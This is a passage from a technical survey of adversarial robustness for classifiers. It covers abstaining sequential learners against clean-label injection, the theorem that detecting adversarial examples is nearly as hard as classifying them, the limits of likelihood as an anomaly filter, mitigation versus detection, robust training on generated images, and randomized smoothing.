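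All the blocks look alike to the learner. If it always abstains, it abstains on 1,000 clean inputs. If it answers 0 until it sees the child with label 1, it makes a mistake in about 63% of the blocks, or about 630 mistakes. A learner that knows D can abstain on every input that D never produces and answer 0 on the rest, so it makes at most one mistake.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first algorithm for an unknown D that works for every class of finite VC dimension. Their algorithm, AbstainBoost, runs a separate copy of a shattering-probability learner for every set of rounds up to a certain size. Each copy estimates the shattering probabilities from the inputs in its set, treating them as clean. At least one set contains only clean inputs, so at least one copy is correct to treat them this way, though the learner can't tell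 which.

AbstainBoost then has to combine the copies with no indication of which one is good. It ignores any copy that has made more mistakes than a good one would. Any remaining copy that has answered many times must have been right most of the time, so AbstainBoost disregards each copy's early answers and takes weighted majority votes over the later ones. It abstains only when this leaves no answers to vote on.

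For any α between 0 and 1/3, AbstainBoost makes a number of mistakes proportional to T^(3α), and its expected number of abstentions on clean inputs is at most of order

d² · log^(5/3)(T) · T^(1−α).

The two powers of T are equal at T^(3/4). Because of the logarithm, the bound on abstentions falls below T only after about half a billion rounds, even with d = 1 and constants left out. The number of copies is also extremely large, so the theorem shows only what is possible in principle.

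Blanchard and colleagues lowered the balanced error to order √(dT) and proved that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The same holds for unequal trade-offs, where a learner can make about T^α mistakes and abstain on about dT^(1−α) clean inputs. They replaced the shattering probabilities with something the learner can compute from its own history.

The obvious replacement is an estimate, but an adversary can distort it. To estimate ρ₁, the learner could set aside each past input in turn, check whether the other inputs' labels determine its label, and compute the share of inputs whose labels are not determined. If an adversary injects many copies of an old input, the copies determine each other's labels, so this share falls towards zero although the learner has learned nothing new.

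Blanchard and colleagues therefore replace the average with a weighted count of all the sets of past inputs that the remaining labels leave completely open, where a set of size k has weight β^k. Injected copies can't dilute this count. A new input raises it by a factor of at most 1 + β, a mistake cuts it by at least a quarter, and it never falls below 1, so the learner makes at most about 3.5βT mistakes. They also show that among the first i clean inputs, only about 2d/β would cause an abstention if they arrived last. Each of the i inputs is equally likely to arrive last, so the i-th clean input causes an abstention with probability at most about 2d/(βi). Giving older inputs more weight removes a factor of log T from the total.

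This argument requires an oblivious adversary, which fixes all its injections before the stream begins. An adaptive adversary reacts to earlier clean inputs, so reordering those inputs would change the injections. AbstainBoost has a similar problem, since an adaptive adversary can choose inputs for which the estimates happen to be wrong. Both papers handle adaptive adversaries only for classes with a finite "reduction dimension", which limits how many different sets of rules can remain after a few labels. Linear classifiers have this property. It is still unknown whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against adaptive adversaries.

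The bounds for adaptive adversaries are also weak at realistic stream lengths. For linear classifiers in p dimensions, Blanchard and colleagues bound the balanced error by a quantity of order p⁵ · √T · log⁵ T. In the plane, this is smaller than T only once the stream reaches roughly 10^20 inputs, ignoring constants. Edelman and Goel's bound for the plane grows faster, like T^(2/3) up to a logarithmic factor, but it is much smaller for a million rounds.

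All these results assume correct labels. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) extends the model to noisy labels for thresholds.

### How much is a model of D worth?

A perfect model of D reduces the error from order √(dT) to order d log T in the worst case, even against adaptive adversaries. The saving is large in the tree example but almost zero for thresholds.

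This saving requires the labels that arrive after each answer. An error of √(dT) over T rounds is √(d/T) per round, which matches Rejectron's rate up to a logarithmic factor. Rejectron never receives the labels of the test inputs, and the lower bound of Goldwasser and colleagues shows that knowing D wouldn't improve its rate. In the stream, the learner receives the correct label after every mistake, and knowing D lets it choose which mistakes to risk.

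An approximate model is enough to keep mistakes low. In the proof of Blanchard and colleagues, the bound on mistakes never uses the fact that the probabilities in Θ come from the true distribution. A learner that uses a generative model D_C in place of D therefore has the same bound, however bad the model is. Only the number of abstentions grows. Under D_C, an input causes an abstention with probability at most 2/β. If D_C is at Hellinger distance η from D, the risk bound for distribution shift turns this into at most

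(√(2/β) + √2 · η)²

under D. With β = T, this is close to 2η² per clean input once T is large.

The table gives the resulting bounds for VC dimension 1 and a million rounds. The last row uses the simpler, unweighted version of the counting method, with β chosen to balance the two columns. Its bounds hold only for oblivious adversaries.

| What the learner knows about D | Mistakes | Expected abstentions on clean inputs |
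|---|---|---|
| D exactly | 48 | 2 |
| A model with η = 0.01 | 48 | 242 |
| A model with η = 0.05 | 48 | 5,202 |
| Nothing | 9,900 | 10,100 |

A fixed model becomes less useful as the stream gets longer, because the bound with the model grows in proportion to T, while the bound without one grows only slightly faster than √T. A model with η = 0.05 stops improving the bound after about 20 million rounds.

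The model here can be an ordinary sampler, since the learner only needs probabilities. This avoids the quantum protocol's problem with random seeds that stay entangled with the output. Computing the probabilities still takes a lot of computation. Edelman and Goel note that estimating them directly from samples would take T^(O(d)) samples, and Blanchard and colleagues expect the running time to be exponential in d.

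A learner could also use a stock of clean inputs instead of a model. Yu and Blanchard proved that, against an oblivious adversary, a stock proportional to d²/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, keeps the number of mistakes below 5d² log(1/ε) and the expected share of clean abstentions below 18ε. Reducing the expected number of abstentions to a constant this way would require a stock larger than the stream. Edelman and Goel list the minimum number of samples needed as an open question.

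### What if the learner has to answer?

These guarantees don't penalise abstentions on the adversary's inputs. That makes sense if someone else can take over, such as a doctor, a content moderator or the driver of a partly automated car. Without a fallback, the learner has to guess, and most of the benefit disappears.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that Rejectron's abstention rate under a test distribution D′ is at most its abstention rate under D plus the total variation distance between D and D′. If every abstention counted as an error, the learner's risk under D′ could therefore exceed its combined rate of errors and abstentions by up to the total variation distance. Any accurate classifier has a guarantee of this form without abstaining.

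In the sequential model, an adversary can place every injected input in the middle of the gap where the threshold may still lie, and a learner that must always answer gets about half of these inputs wrong. With 500,000 injected inputs in a million rounds, that learner makes about 250,000 mistakes, while the cautious learner makes none and abstains on about 28 clean inputs.

Even with a fallback, an adversary can use abstentions to make a system useless. In the earlier Gaussian version of CIFAR-10, a barely visible shift produced a distribution that hardly overlaps with D, so the guarantee would allow Rejectron to abstain on practically every altered picture. Classifiers that are robust over a perturbation set have to classify these pictures correctly. The quantum protocol would do no better than Rejectron, since it would reject the whole batch.

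Ordinary changes in the world can cause far fewer abstentions. If no input is more than twice as common under D′ as under D, the abstention rate at most doubles. But Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a learner may abstain more often on groups of people who are rare in its training data, and they advise against using the method where this would do harm.

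## Is detecting an adversarial input easier than classifying it?

The quantum protocol and the abstaining learners both screen inputs instead of answering every one. Many researchers have built detectors because noticing that something is wrong with an input seems easier than labelling it correctly. For small perturbations, the advantage is limited. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that works up to distance ε can be turned into a classifier that works up to ε/2, if computing time doesn't matter.

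### From a detector to a classifier

A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an input x if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the same label or rejects. Rejecting x itself counts as an error, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything.

The new classifier treats a possibly altered input z as follows.

1. Run the detector on z. If it gives a label, output that label.
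2. If it rejects z, search for an input within ε/2 of z that it accepts, and output that input's label.
3. If no such input exists, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on x, and an adversary moves x by at most ε/2 to reach z. The search in step 2 always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of z and therefore within ε of x, where the detector gives no label except x's. So the classifier labels z correctly, and its robust risk at distance ε/2 is at most the detector's robust risk at distance ε.

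Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times. A receiver who accepts only 000 and 111 can detect up to two flipped bits, while one who picks the closer of the two can correct only one.

The reduction also works in reverse. Given a classifier robust at distance ε/2, a detector can reject z whenever some input within ε/2 of z gets a different label from z. Suppose z is within ε of the original input x, and this detector accepts z with the wrong label. Then every input within ε/2 of z has that wrong label, including the point halfway between x and z. But that point is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier labels it correctly, which is a contradiction. This argument needs a halfway point, which exists for the usual distances between images but not for every measure of distance. The detector also rejects some ordinary inputs, so its standard risk can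 be as high as the classifier's robust risk.

The search makes both constructions impractical. If ε/2 is 4 colour steps, a CIFAR-10 image has up to 9^3072 neighbours, a number with over 2,900 digits. For a neural network, Tramèr regards finding an accepted neighbour as an intractable optimisation problem.

The search uses no extra training examples, though, so lower bounds on the number of examples also apply to detectors. If no learner can produce a classifier robust at distance ε using m training examples, none can produce a detector robust at distance 2ε using the same number. In the Gaussian setting of Schmidt and colleagues, where the number of examples needed grows like ε², allowing rejection lowers the bound by a factor of four, but the bound still grows at the same rate with the number of coordinates. Computational hardness doesn't carry over. In the cryptographic tasks of Bubeck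 and colleagues, a robust detector would yield only an inefficient robust classifier, which their results don't rule out.

### What published detectors imply

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For each one, he added up the reported rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors, which gives a lower limit on the claimed robust accuracy. He then compared this limit with the robust accuracy of the best classifier known in 2021 at half the distance. Twelve of the detectors implied a classifier more robust than that one. The table shows some of the results, including one detector whose claim was plausible.

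| Data set | Allowed change ε | Detector's claimed robust accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.9 (straight-line distance) | at least 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (straight-line distance) | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps per colour value | at least 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 steps per colour value | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26 steps per colour value | at least 80% | 44% |
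| ImageNet | 10 steps per colour value | at least 76% | 30% |

The MNIST claim can't be right. A distance of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so the perturbation set of a typical image contains real images of other digits.

Classifiers have improved since 2021, but the other claims still imply unusually robust ones. The detector that allows 20 steps implies a classifier with 81% accuracy at 10 steps. The most robust model on RobustBench reaches 75.28% at 8 steps, and its accuracy can't be higher at 10.

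A surprising claim could still be true, since unlimited computation at labelling time might make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr doubts this because current methods seem to lack data more than computation. For example, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images. A simpler explanation for the surprising claims is that most of the 14 papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Stronger attacks later broke many of these detectors.

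Results for methods with mathematically certified robustness fit the theorem well. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4 steps, and a separately developed detector had 37% at 8 steps. At twice those distances, the classifier had 33% and the detector had 32%.

The theorem applies only to perturbation sets based on a true distance, in which two changes of size ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, doesn't have this property. The theorem also doesn't cover the 2021 protocol, which sets no limit on how far an input may move.

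### Likelihood is a poor filter

An obvious way to detect adversarial inputs with a generative model is to reject every input to which the model assigns low probability. Experiments with image models gave discouraging results. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) found that models trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

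This can happen even if the model is perfect. Let D be a Gaussian with 3,072 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its density decreases with distance from the centre, and nearly all its samples lie at a distance of about 55. Samples from a Gaussian with half the standard deviation lie at about 28, so they have a higher density under D than D's own samples. Yet D would practically never produce them.

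A typicality test avoids this mistake by accepting an input only if its log density is close to the average for D. But it would also accept an input with 55 in one coordinate and 0 in all the others, because that input is at the usual distance from the centre.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) gives a more general reason for these failures. Density depends on how the data is recorded. Suppose a quantity x is uniform between 0 and 1, so every value has density 1. If an instrument records x² instead, the density at x = 0.1 becomes 5 and the density at x = 0.9 becomes about 0.56. The first value now looks nine times as probable as the second, although x² contains the same information as x.

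Le Lan and Dinh proved that a suitable invertible re-encoding can give the inputs almost any densities. Fixing the overall distribution in advance doesn't fix the density of each input. In two or more dimensions, for any two inputs, some re-encoding swaps their densities and leaves the distribution unchanged. The proof first maps the distribution to a uniform one. It then rotates a small region around the midpoint of the two inputs, turning the inner part half a circle and leaving the edge in place. This swaps the inputs without changing any volumes, so the distribution stays uniform, and undoing the first map restores the original distribution.

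They also give an example with pixels. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black spread evenly over a range of colours, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The white pixels occupy a much smaller range of colours than the black ones, so both have a density of about 0.001. A density filter would reject only the dark grey pixels, but a person looking at the image would pick out the white ones.

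Another explanation for the experimental results is that the models are inaccurate. Researchers who hold this view assume that house numbers lie entirely outside the distribution of CIFAR-10 images, so a perfect model would give them density zero. Le Lan and Dinh doubt this, because even slight noise in the images would make the two distributions overlap.

Digital inputs have probabilities instead of densities, and an invertible re-encoding doesn't change those probabilities. However, they still depend on how finely we choose to divide the colours. If D is uniform over bit strings, as in the earlier argument against classical certificates, likelihood can't separate any inputs.

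One remedy is to divide the density under D by the density under a second distribution that describes the anomalies. Re-encoding changes both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But the user has to guess the anomaly distribution, and an adversary can choose a different one. The quantum certificate doesn't have the encoding problem because it compares whole distributions, and the Hellinger distance between two distributions is the same in every invertible encoding.

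### Detection and mitigation

A defender who detects an attack can refuse to answer. Another defence is mitigation, which means answering correctly even where the published model would be wrong. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025; Gluch is spelled Głuch in the 2021 reduction) compares the two using a three-round game.

1. The defender trains a model f on samples from D and sends it to the attacker, but may keep some private information.
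2. The attacker sends back a batch of inputs.
3. The defender either flags the batch as suspicious or lets it through. In the mitigation version, the defender also supplies new answers.

In both versions, f must have low standard risk, and the defender must rarely flag ordinary batches. A detection defence succeeds if, with high probability, it flags any batch on which f makes more than a few errors. A mitigation defence succeeds if nearly all its new answers are correct whenever it doesn't flag the batch. All parties must run in polynomial time, and there is no perturbation set.

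A classification task has a detection defence exactly when it has a mitigation defence. A defender who can detect attacks can mitigate by giving f's answers and flagging the same batches. A defender who can mitigate can detect by comparing the mitigation's answers with f's and flagging the batch if they often differ. This works because each input has only one correct label. On ordinary batches both sets of answers are nearly all correct, so they rarely differ. If an attack makes many of f's answers wrong and the mitigation's answers are still correct, the two sets often differ. The conversion increases the permitted error and failure rates by constant factors of at most 8. Unlike Tramèr's constructions, it needs no search and is efficient.

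*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) shows how to remove hidden backdoors from models without being able to detect them, when the correct labels have a suitable structure. This doesn't contradict the equivalence, which assumes that the defender trained the model honestly.

Comparing two models' answers does not work for generative tasks, because one question can have many good answers and two correct models will usually disagree. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task that, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender can protect by mitigation but not by detection.

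Every input in this task has a level ℓ and includes a proof that someone holds ℓ different digital signatures. A correct answer must include a proof for about √ℓ more signatures. The proofs don't reveal the signatures and nobody can forge new ones, so the only way to get more is to draw more samples from D. A model trained on K samples therefore fails above some level of order K. Its standard risk is still tiny, because level ℓ has probability 2^−ℓ. Half of the inputs are encrypted in a way that allows a model to compute a correct encrypted answer without access to the level.

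A correct answer also serves as an input at a higher level, so anyone can reach inputs that are too hard for the published model by repeatedly feeding its answers back to it. This takes a number of steps proportional to √K, far fewer than the number of training samples. These inputs look like any others when encrypted, so no efficient detector flags them noticeably more often than ordinary inputs.

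A mitigating defender doesn't have to recognise such an input. The defender draws a number of fresh samples proportional to √K, combines their signatures with those kept from training, and can then answer at every level the attacker could have reached. This works because the attacker has seen only the weaker, published model and has fewer samples than the defender. For this artificial task, giving a correct answer is easier than detecting the attack.

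### Either an attack or a defence

In October 2026, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss released a heavily revised version of the paper, retitled *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* The generative result still holds, but the attacker now needs a number of samples proportional to √K, up to logarithmic factors, rather than the constant number in the 2025 version. A second generative task gives the same separation in computing time instead of samples.

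The equivalence for classification remains valid under the 2025 definitions, but the revision defines detection more weakly. A defence now only has to flag the attacker's inputs at a different rate from ordinary ones, even if it flags ordinary inputs often. The 2025 version described its definition of detection as essentially equivalent to the guarantee behind Rejectron, but the revision lists several differences. For example, the new kind of defence has to fix its flagging rule before the attacker chooses any inputs.

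The main new result for classification concerns transferable attacks. A transferable attack generates inputs on which every defender up to a certain size often errs, although each defender flags them about as often as ordinary inputs. Size here means the number of gates in a circuit. Suppose a circuit of size √S/(4 log S) can learn the task to standard risk ε with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is below 4%. Then at least one of the following exists:

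- **A transferable attack** of size proportional to S. Every defender of size up to √S/log S errs on its inputs with probability at least 10ε, and flags them at a rate within ε of the rate for ordinary inputs.
- **A defence** of size proportional to S, plus the cost of running the classifier. Against every attacker of size up to ¾ · √S/log S, either its error rate is below 25ε or its flagging rate differs from the ordinary rate by at least ε²/2.

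The attack may exist for some input lengths and the defence for others, so the theorem guarantees only that one of the two exists for at least half of all lengths.

The winning side needs roughly the square of the losing side's computing power. If S is 10^12 gates, the losing side has about 25,000, ignoring constants.

This quadratic gap comes from the proof, which sets up a game between all small attackers and all small defenders. The score combines how often the defender answers correctly with how differently it flags the two kinds of inputs. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, either some random mixture of attackers does well against every defender, or some mixture of defenders does well against every attacker. If the circuits on each side have size s, a mixture of about s log s of them is nearly optimal, so a single circuit containing the whole mixture has size around s², up to logarithmic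 factors. If a mixture of defenders does well, the proof combines it with an ordinary trained classifier and flags inputs partly based on whether the two disagree, as in the 2025 equivalence.

The guarantee for the defence is weak. With ε = 1%, the error rate can be almost 25%, or the flagging rates may differ by only 0.005 percentage points. Noticing a difference this small could take hundreds of millions of inputs.

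Both outcomes occur. For thresholds on uniformly random numbers, flagging an input whenever the cautious learner would abstain is a good defence against attackers of any size.

The example of a transferable attack uses public-key encryption. Every ordinary input contains a public key, a visible bit and an encryption of the same bit, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. A classifier that copies the visible bit has zero standard risk. The attack produces inputs in which the visible and encrypted bits are independent, so this classifier is wrong half the time. Without the secret key, no efficient defender can distinguish these inputs from ordinary ones or label them noticeably better than by guessing. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss also show that adding an encrypted bit to the inputs of any classification task can make the task vulnerable in the same way.

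In principle, the swap test can detect this attack even though no efficient test on ordinary strings can. Half of the attack's probability falls on inputs that D never produces, so its Hellinger distance from D is about 0.54. If the generative model were perfect, a prover who sent the attack's quantum sample would pass at most 75% of the tests. But the random bits used for the encryption may prevent the verifier from efficiently preparing the quantum sample of D.

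## Does the division work for small perturbations in practice?

The quantum protocol needs inputs that cameras do not supply. Two classical methods also combine a generative model with a classifier, and researchers have tested both on real images. One trains a robust classifier on generated images. The other adds random noise to each input, removes it with a diffusion model and takes a vote among an ordinary classifier's answers. Both defend only against small changes from a fixed perturbation set.

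### Training on a proxy distribution

A proxy distribution is an approximation of the true distribution D that is easier to sample from, such as the distribution D_C of a generative model's outputs. A learner can train a robust classifier on as many samples from the proxy as needed, but the classifier must also be robust on D. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) proved an upper bound on how much robustness the classifier can lose between the proxy and D.

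They measure robustness by the average distance to an error. For a labelled example (x, y), they take the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier f does not label y, and then average over D:

Rob(f, D) = E[distance from x to the nearest x′ with f(x′) ≠ y].

The robustness on D is at least the robustness on the generated training examples minus two penalties. The generalization penalty is the drop from those training examples to new generated ones, and more generated examples can shrink it. The distribution-shift penalty is the difference between D_C and D, which more examples can't shrink. The theorem bounds the second penalty:

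|Rob(f, D_C) − Rob(f, D)| ≤ W(D_C, D).

Here W is the conditional Wasserstein distance. Calculating it means pairing the generated images of each class with real images of the same class so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, then averaging these minimum averages over the classes. The theorem assumes that each class is equally common under both distributions.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. Suppose the pairing matches a real image x with a generated image z, and x′ is the nearest error to z. The distance from x to x′ is at most the distance from x to z plus the distance from z to x′. Averaging over all pairs gives Rob(f, D) ≤ W + Rob(f, D_C), and swapping the roles of x and z gives Rob(f, D_C) ≤ W + Rob(f, D). No bound that holds for every classifier can be smaller, because the robustness changes by exactly W when D_C is D with every input moved the same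 fraction of the way towards its nearest error.

An average distance is not the same as a robust risk. If every input has its nearest error at distance 4, the robust risk at ε = 3 is zero. If half the inputs are themselves errors and the other half have their nearest error at distance 8, the average is also 4 but the robust risk is 50%. The same pairing does give a bound on the robust risk, at the cost of some distance. If x and z are within a of each other and z has no error within ε + a, then x has no error within ε. By Markov's inequality, at most a share W/a of the pairs are further apart than a, so

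robust risk on D at ε ≤ robust risk on D_C at ε + a, plus W/a.

For example, if W were 0.1 colour steps, a classifier with a robust risk of 25% at 9 steps on generated images would have a robust risk of at most 35% at 8 steps on real images.

This theorem tolerates errors in the generative model that would ruin the quantum protocol. In the earlier example where the model adds 1 to every colour value, the Hellinger distance is 1, but W is only one colour step if we measure distance by the largest change to any colour value. The same contrast occurs with real image models. Sehwag and colleagues trained an ordinary network to tell real CIFAR-10 images from the outputs of DDPM, a diffusion model, and it was right 98.3% of the time. The total variation distance is therefore at least about 0.97, so the Hellinger distance is above 0.68. An honest prover would pass fewer than two thirds of the swap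 tests against this model. Yet of all the images tested, DDPM's were the best for robust training.

W is hard to estimate from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues used a substitute. They trained networks to tell real from generated images while an adversary perturbed both, and measured how quickly accuracy fell to 50% as the allowed perturbation grew. A quick fall gives a low score and means that small changes can make the two kinds of images look alike. The score was 0.06 for DDPM and between 0.32 and 1.55 for six generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. Ranking the seven models by this score matched their ranking by how well robustness transferred to real images, whereas ranking them by FID, a standard score for sample quality, wrongly put a GAN first. A low score is encouraging but doesn't bound the loss of robustness, because they proved only that W is at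 least four times the ideal score.

### What must the generated images be like?

DDPM produces images without labels, so an ordinary classifier has to label them before robust training can start. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, asked when this procedure gives a classifier as robust as training on D itself. They call an input realistic if D can produce it, and assume that no realistic input has another with a different label in its perturbation set. Two conditions are enough for a classifier of any size:

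- the labelling classifier is right on every realistic input;
- D_C equals D.

The second is extremely strict. If the robust classifier has unlimited capacity, two weaker conditions can replace it:

- the model never generates an unrealistic input that lies in the perturbation set of a realistic one and gets a different label from it;
- the model gives some probability to every region of realistic inputs.

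A large enough classifier can fit both the realistic and the unrealistic images, so the unrealistic ones do harm only if their labels conflict with those of nearby realistic images. A generative model that samples from D only 1% of the time and otherwise produces harmless noise meets both weaker conditions, although its Hellinger distance from D is 0.95.

No real system meets the conditions exactly, so Gowal and colleagues tested what happens when one fails. When the classifier labelling the generated images was only 74.47% accurate, a mid-sized network still reached a robust accuracy of 58.15% on CIFAR-10, compared with 54.44% without generated images. In another test, they treated a GAN's outputs as the true distribution and trained on a mixture of 1% GAN outputs and 99% blurry images drawn from a Gaussian fitted to each class. When the 1% covered all ten classes, the largest network's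 robust accuracy was 17 points higher than the smallest's, which fits the prediction that capacity can make up for a poor generative model. Even on real CIFAR-10, adding blurry images of this kind improved robust accuracy by 0.93 points when they made up a fifth of each training batch.

The generative model learns from the same 50,000 images as the classifier, so it adds no new data. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to every learner, including one that generates its own extra examples. Generated images can therefore help only where ordinary adversarial training fails to use all the information in the original images.

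### How much have generated images helped?

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three sizes of network, under the usual limit of 8 colour steps. The first three columns of results come from Gowal and colleagues. The last comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), which used a newer diffusion model, EDM.

| Network | Weights | No generated images | 1 million from DDPM | 100 million from DDPM | 50 million from EDM |
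|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 50.6% | – | 58.5% | – |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 54.4% | 60.7% | 63.4% | 67.2% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 57.1% | 63.6% | 66.1% | 70.7% |

With 100 million generated images, each network gains 8 or 9 points. Going from the smallest network to the largest adds 6.5 points without generated images and 7.6 with them. The gains from generated images and from network size are similar and largely additive. The smallest network with generated images beats the largest without them, although it has 1/24 as many weights.

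Training time also varies across the table, so the images don't account for all of each gain. In the cleanest comparison, adding one million DDPM images raised the middle network from 54.4% to 60.7% under the same training schedule. Switching from DDPM to EDM images raised the largest network from 66.1% to 70.7% with the same number of passes and batch size, and half as many images. Wang and colleagues point out that people can't see the difference between the two models' images.

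Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated the effects more systematically. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million images from generators of different quality, and fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = A/N^a + B/M^b + E,

where N is the number of weights, M is the number of images, and B and E depend on image quality. Better images lower the floor E, which neither a larger network nor more images can do. With the worst generator, the best use of extra computation was mostly a larger network. With good generators, it was to increase the network and the data at about the same rate.

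By this analysis, the 70.7% network was too large for its data. A network with 79 million weights reached 71.6% with the same amount of training computation. Another reached 71.7% after training on generated images alone. The best, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million images, reached 73.7%. The top model in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison of 98 CIFAR-10 models, the newest from 2024, has the same architecture and reached 75.28%.

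*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model in another way, training the classifier to align its internal representations with the diffusion model's. It finds that this consistently improves adversarial training.

The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 altered test images that fooled their best network. They judged that 727 of these no longer clearly showed the original object, and some clearly showed a different one. If people got all the other altered images right, their average accuracy would be 90.5%. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5%. The study is small, and the attack targeted the network rather than the people, but it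 suggests that the perturbation set includes changes that alter what a person sees, and that part of the remaining error is therefore a fault in the benchmark.

Reaching the human level by scaling alone would take roughly 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. The gains also shrink on larger collections. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, Gowal and colleagues raised robust accuracy only from 44.4% to 45.3%, against changes of up to 4 colour steps. Robust networks also remain less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel found that the gap averages about 8 points between networks of the same or a similar architecture.

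### A guarantee from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee, whereas a benchmark shows only that particular attacks failed. Given any classifier f, the smoothed classifier repeatedly adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of the input and outputs the label that f gives most often. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved exactly how far an adversary must move an input to change the smoothed classifier's label.

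Suppose f gives the correct label to a share p of the noisy copies of x. An adversary moves x by a vector of length r, measured in a straight line, so the cloud of noisy copies also moves by r. We know nothing about f except p, so we have to assume that its errors lie where they do the most damage. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, the worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with every error on the far side. Only the noise in the direction of the move then matters, and that is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. The boundary starts at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, and after the move it is r closer. The share of correct answers falls to

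Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

The correct label keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means r is below the certified radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

For example, let σ be 0.5 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and let f be right on 90% of the noisy copies. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the radius is 0.64. After a move of 0.4, f still labels at least 68% of the noisy copies correctly. If f were right on 99% of the copies, the radius would be 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p and σ alone, since f might have the worst-case boundary.

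The noise works by limiting the distribution shift that a small perturbation can cause. Without noise, x and its perturbed version are two different inputs, at Hellinger distance 1. With σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of size 0.5, the distributions of their noisy copies are only 0.34 apart. Cohen and colleagues describe smoothing as a reduction of robust classification to ordinary supervised learning, because it only requires a classifier that is accurate on noisy inputs.

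Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is above 99.993%. This gives a radius of 3.8σ, the most that 100,000 samples can certify. Predicting a label without certifying a radius takes far fewer copies, but the smoothed classifier abstains when the vote is too close. With 100 copies it abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, and an adversary can force more abstentions by moving an input to where the vote is nearly tied.

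### Splitting the task between a denoiser and a classifier

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. On ImageNet, their classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, meaning it labelled 49% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced a way to keep an existing classifier by putting a custom-trained denoiser in front of it. The certificate still holds, because the theorem holds for any procedure f, including one that removes the noise and then classifies.

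*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model trains on images of the form √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise, where α gets smaller as the noise increases. To remove noise of standard deviation σ, the defender chooses α so that (1 − α)/α equals σ², multiplies the noisy image by √α, and uses the model to estimate the clean image. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 to 71.1% without any retraining, compared with 57% for the best earlier method and 33% for the 2020 denoiser. At radius 3, it reached only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method.

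One can make the split precise in the same way as the 2021 reduction. Let r now be the average error rate of the combined procedure on noisy copies of images from D. An image gets a certified radius of at least R unless the procedure errs on at least a share 1 − Φ(R/σ) of its noisy copies. By Markov's inequality,

robust risk at R ≤ r / (1 − Φ(R/σ)).

The error rate r is at most the sum of two parts: the probability that denoising changes the correct label, and the classifier's risk on the denoised images. The first measures the generative model's error, and the second is the classifier's risk under a distribution shift from ordinary images to denoised ones. The robust risk is therefore at most 6.3 times their sum at R = σ, and 44 times at R = 2σ.

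This bound is pessimistic. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, r was about 15%, so under the bound about 95% of images could fail at radius 0.25. Only 23% did, because the errors were concentrated on a minority of the images.

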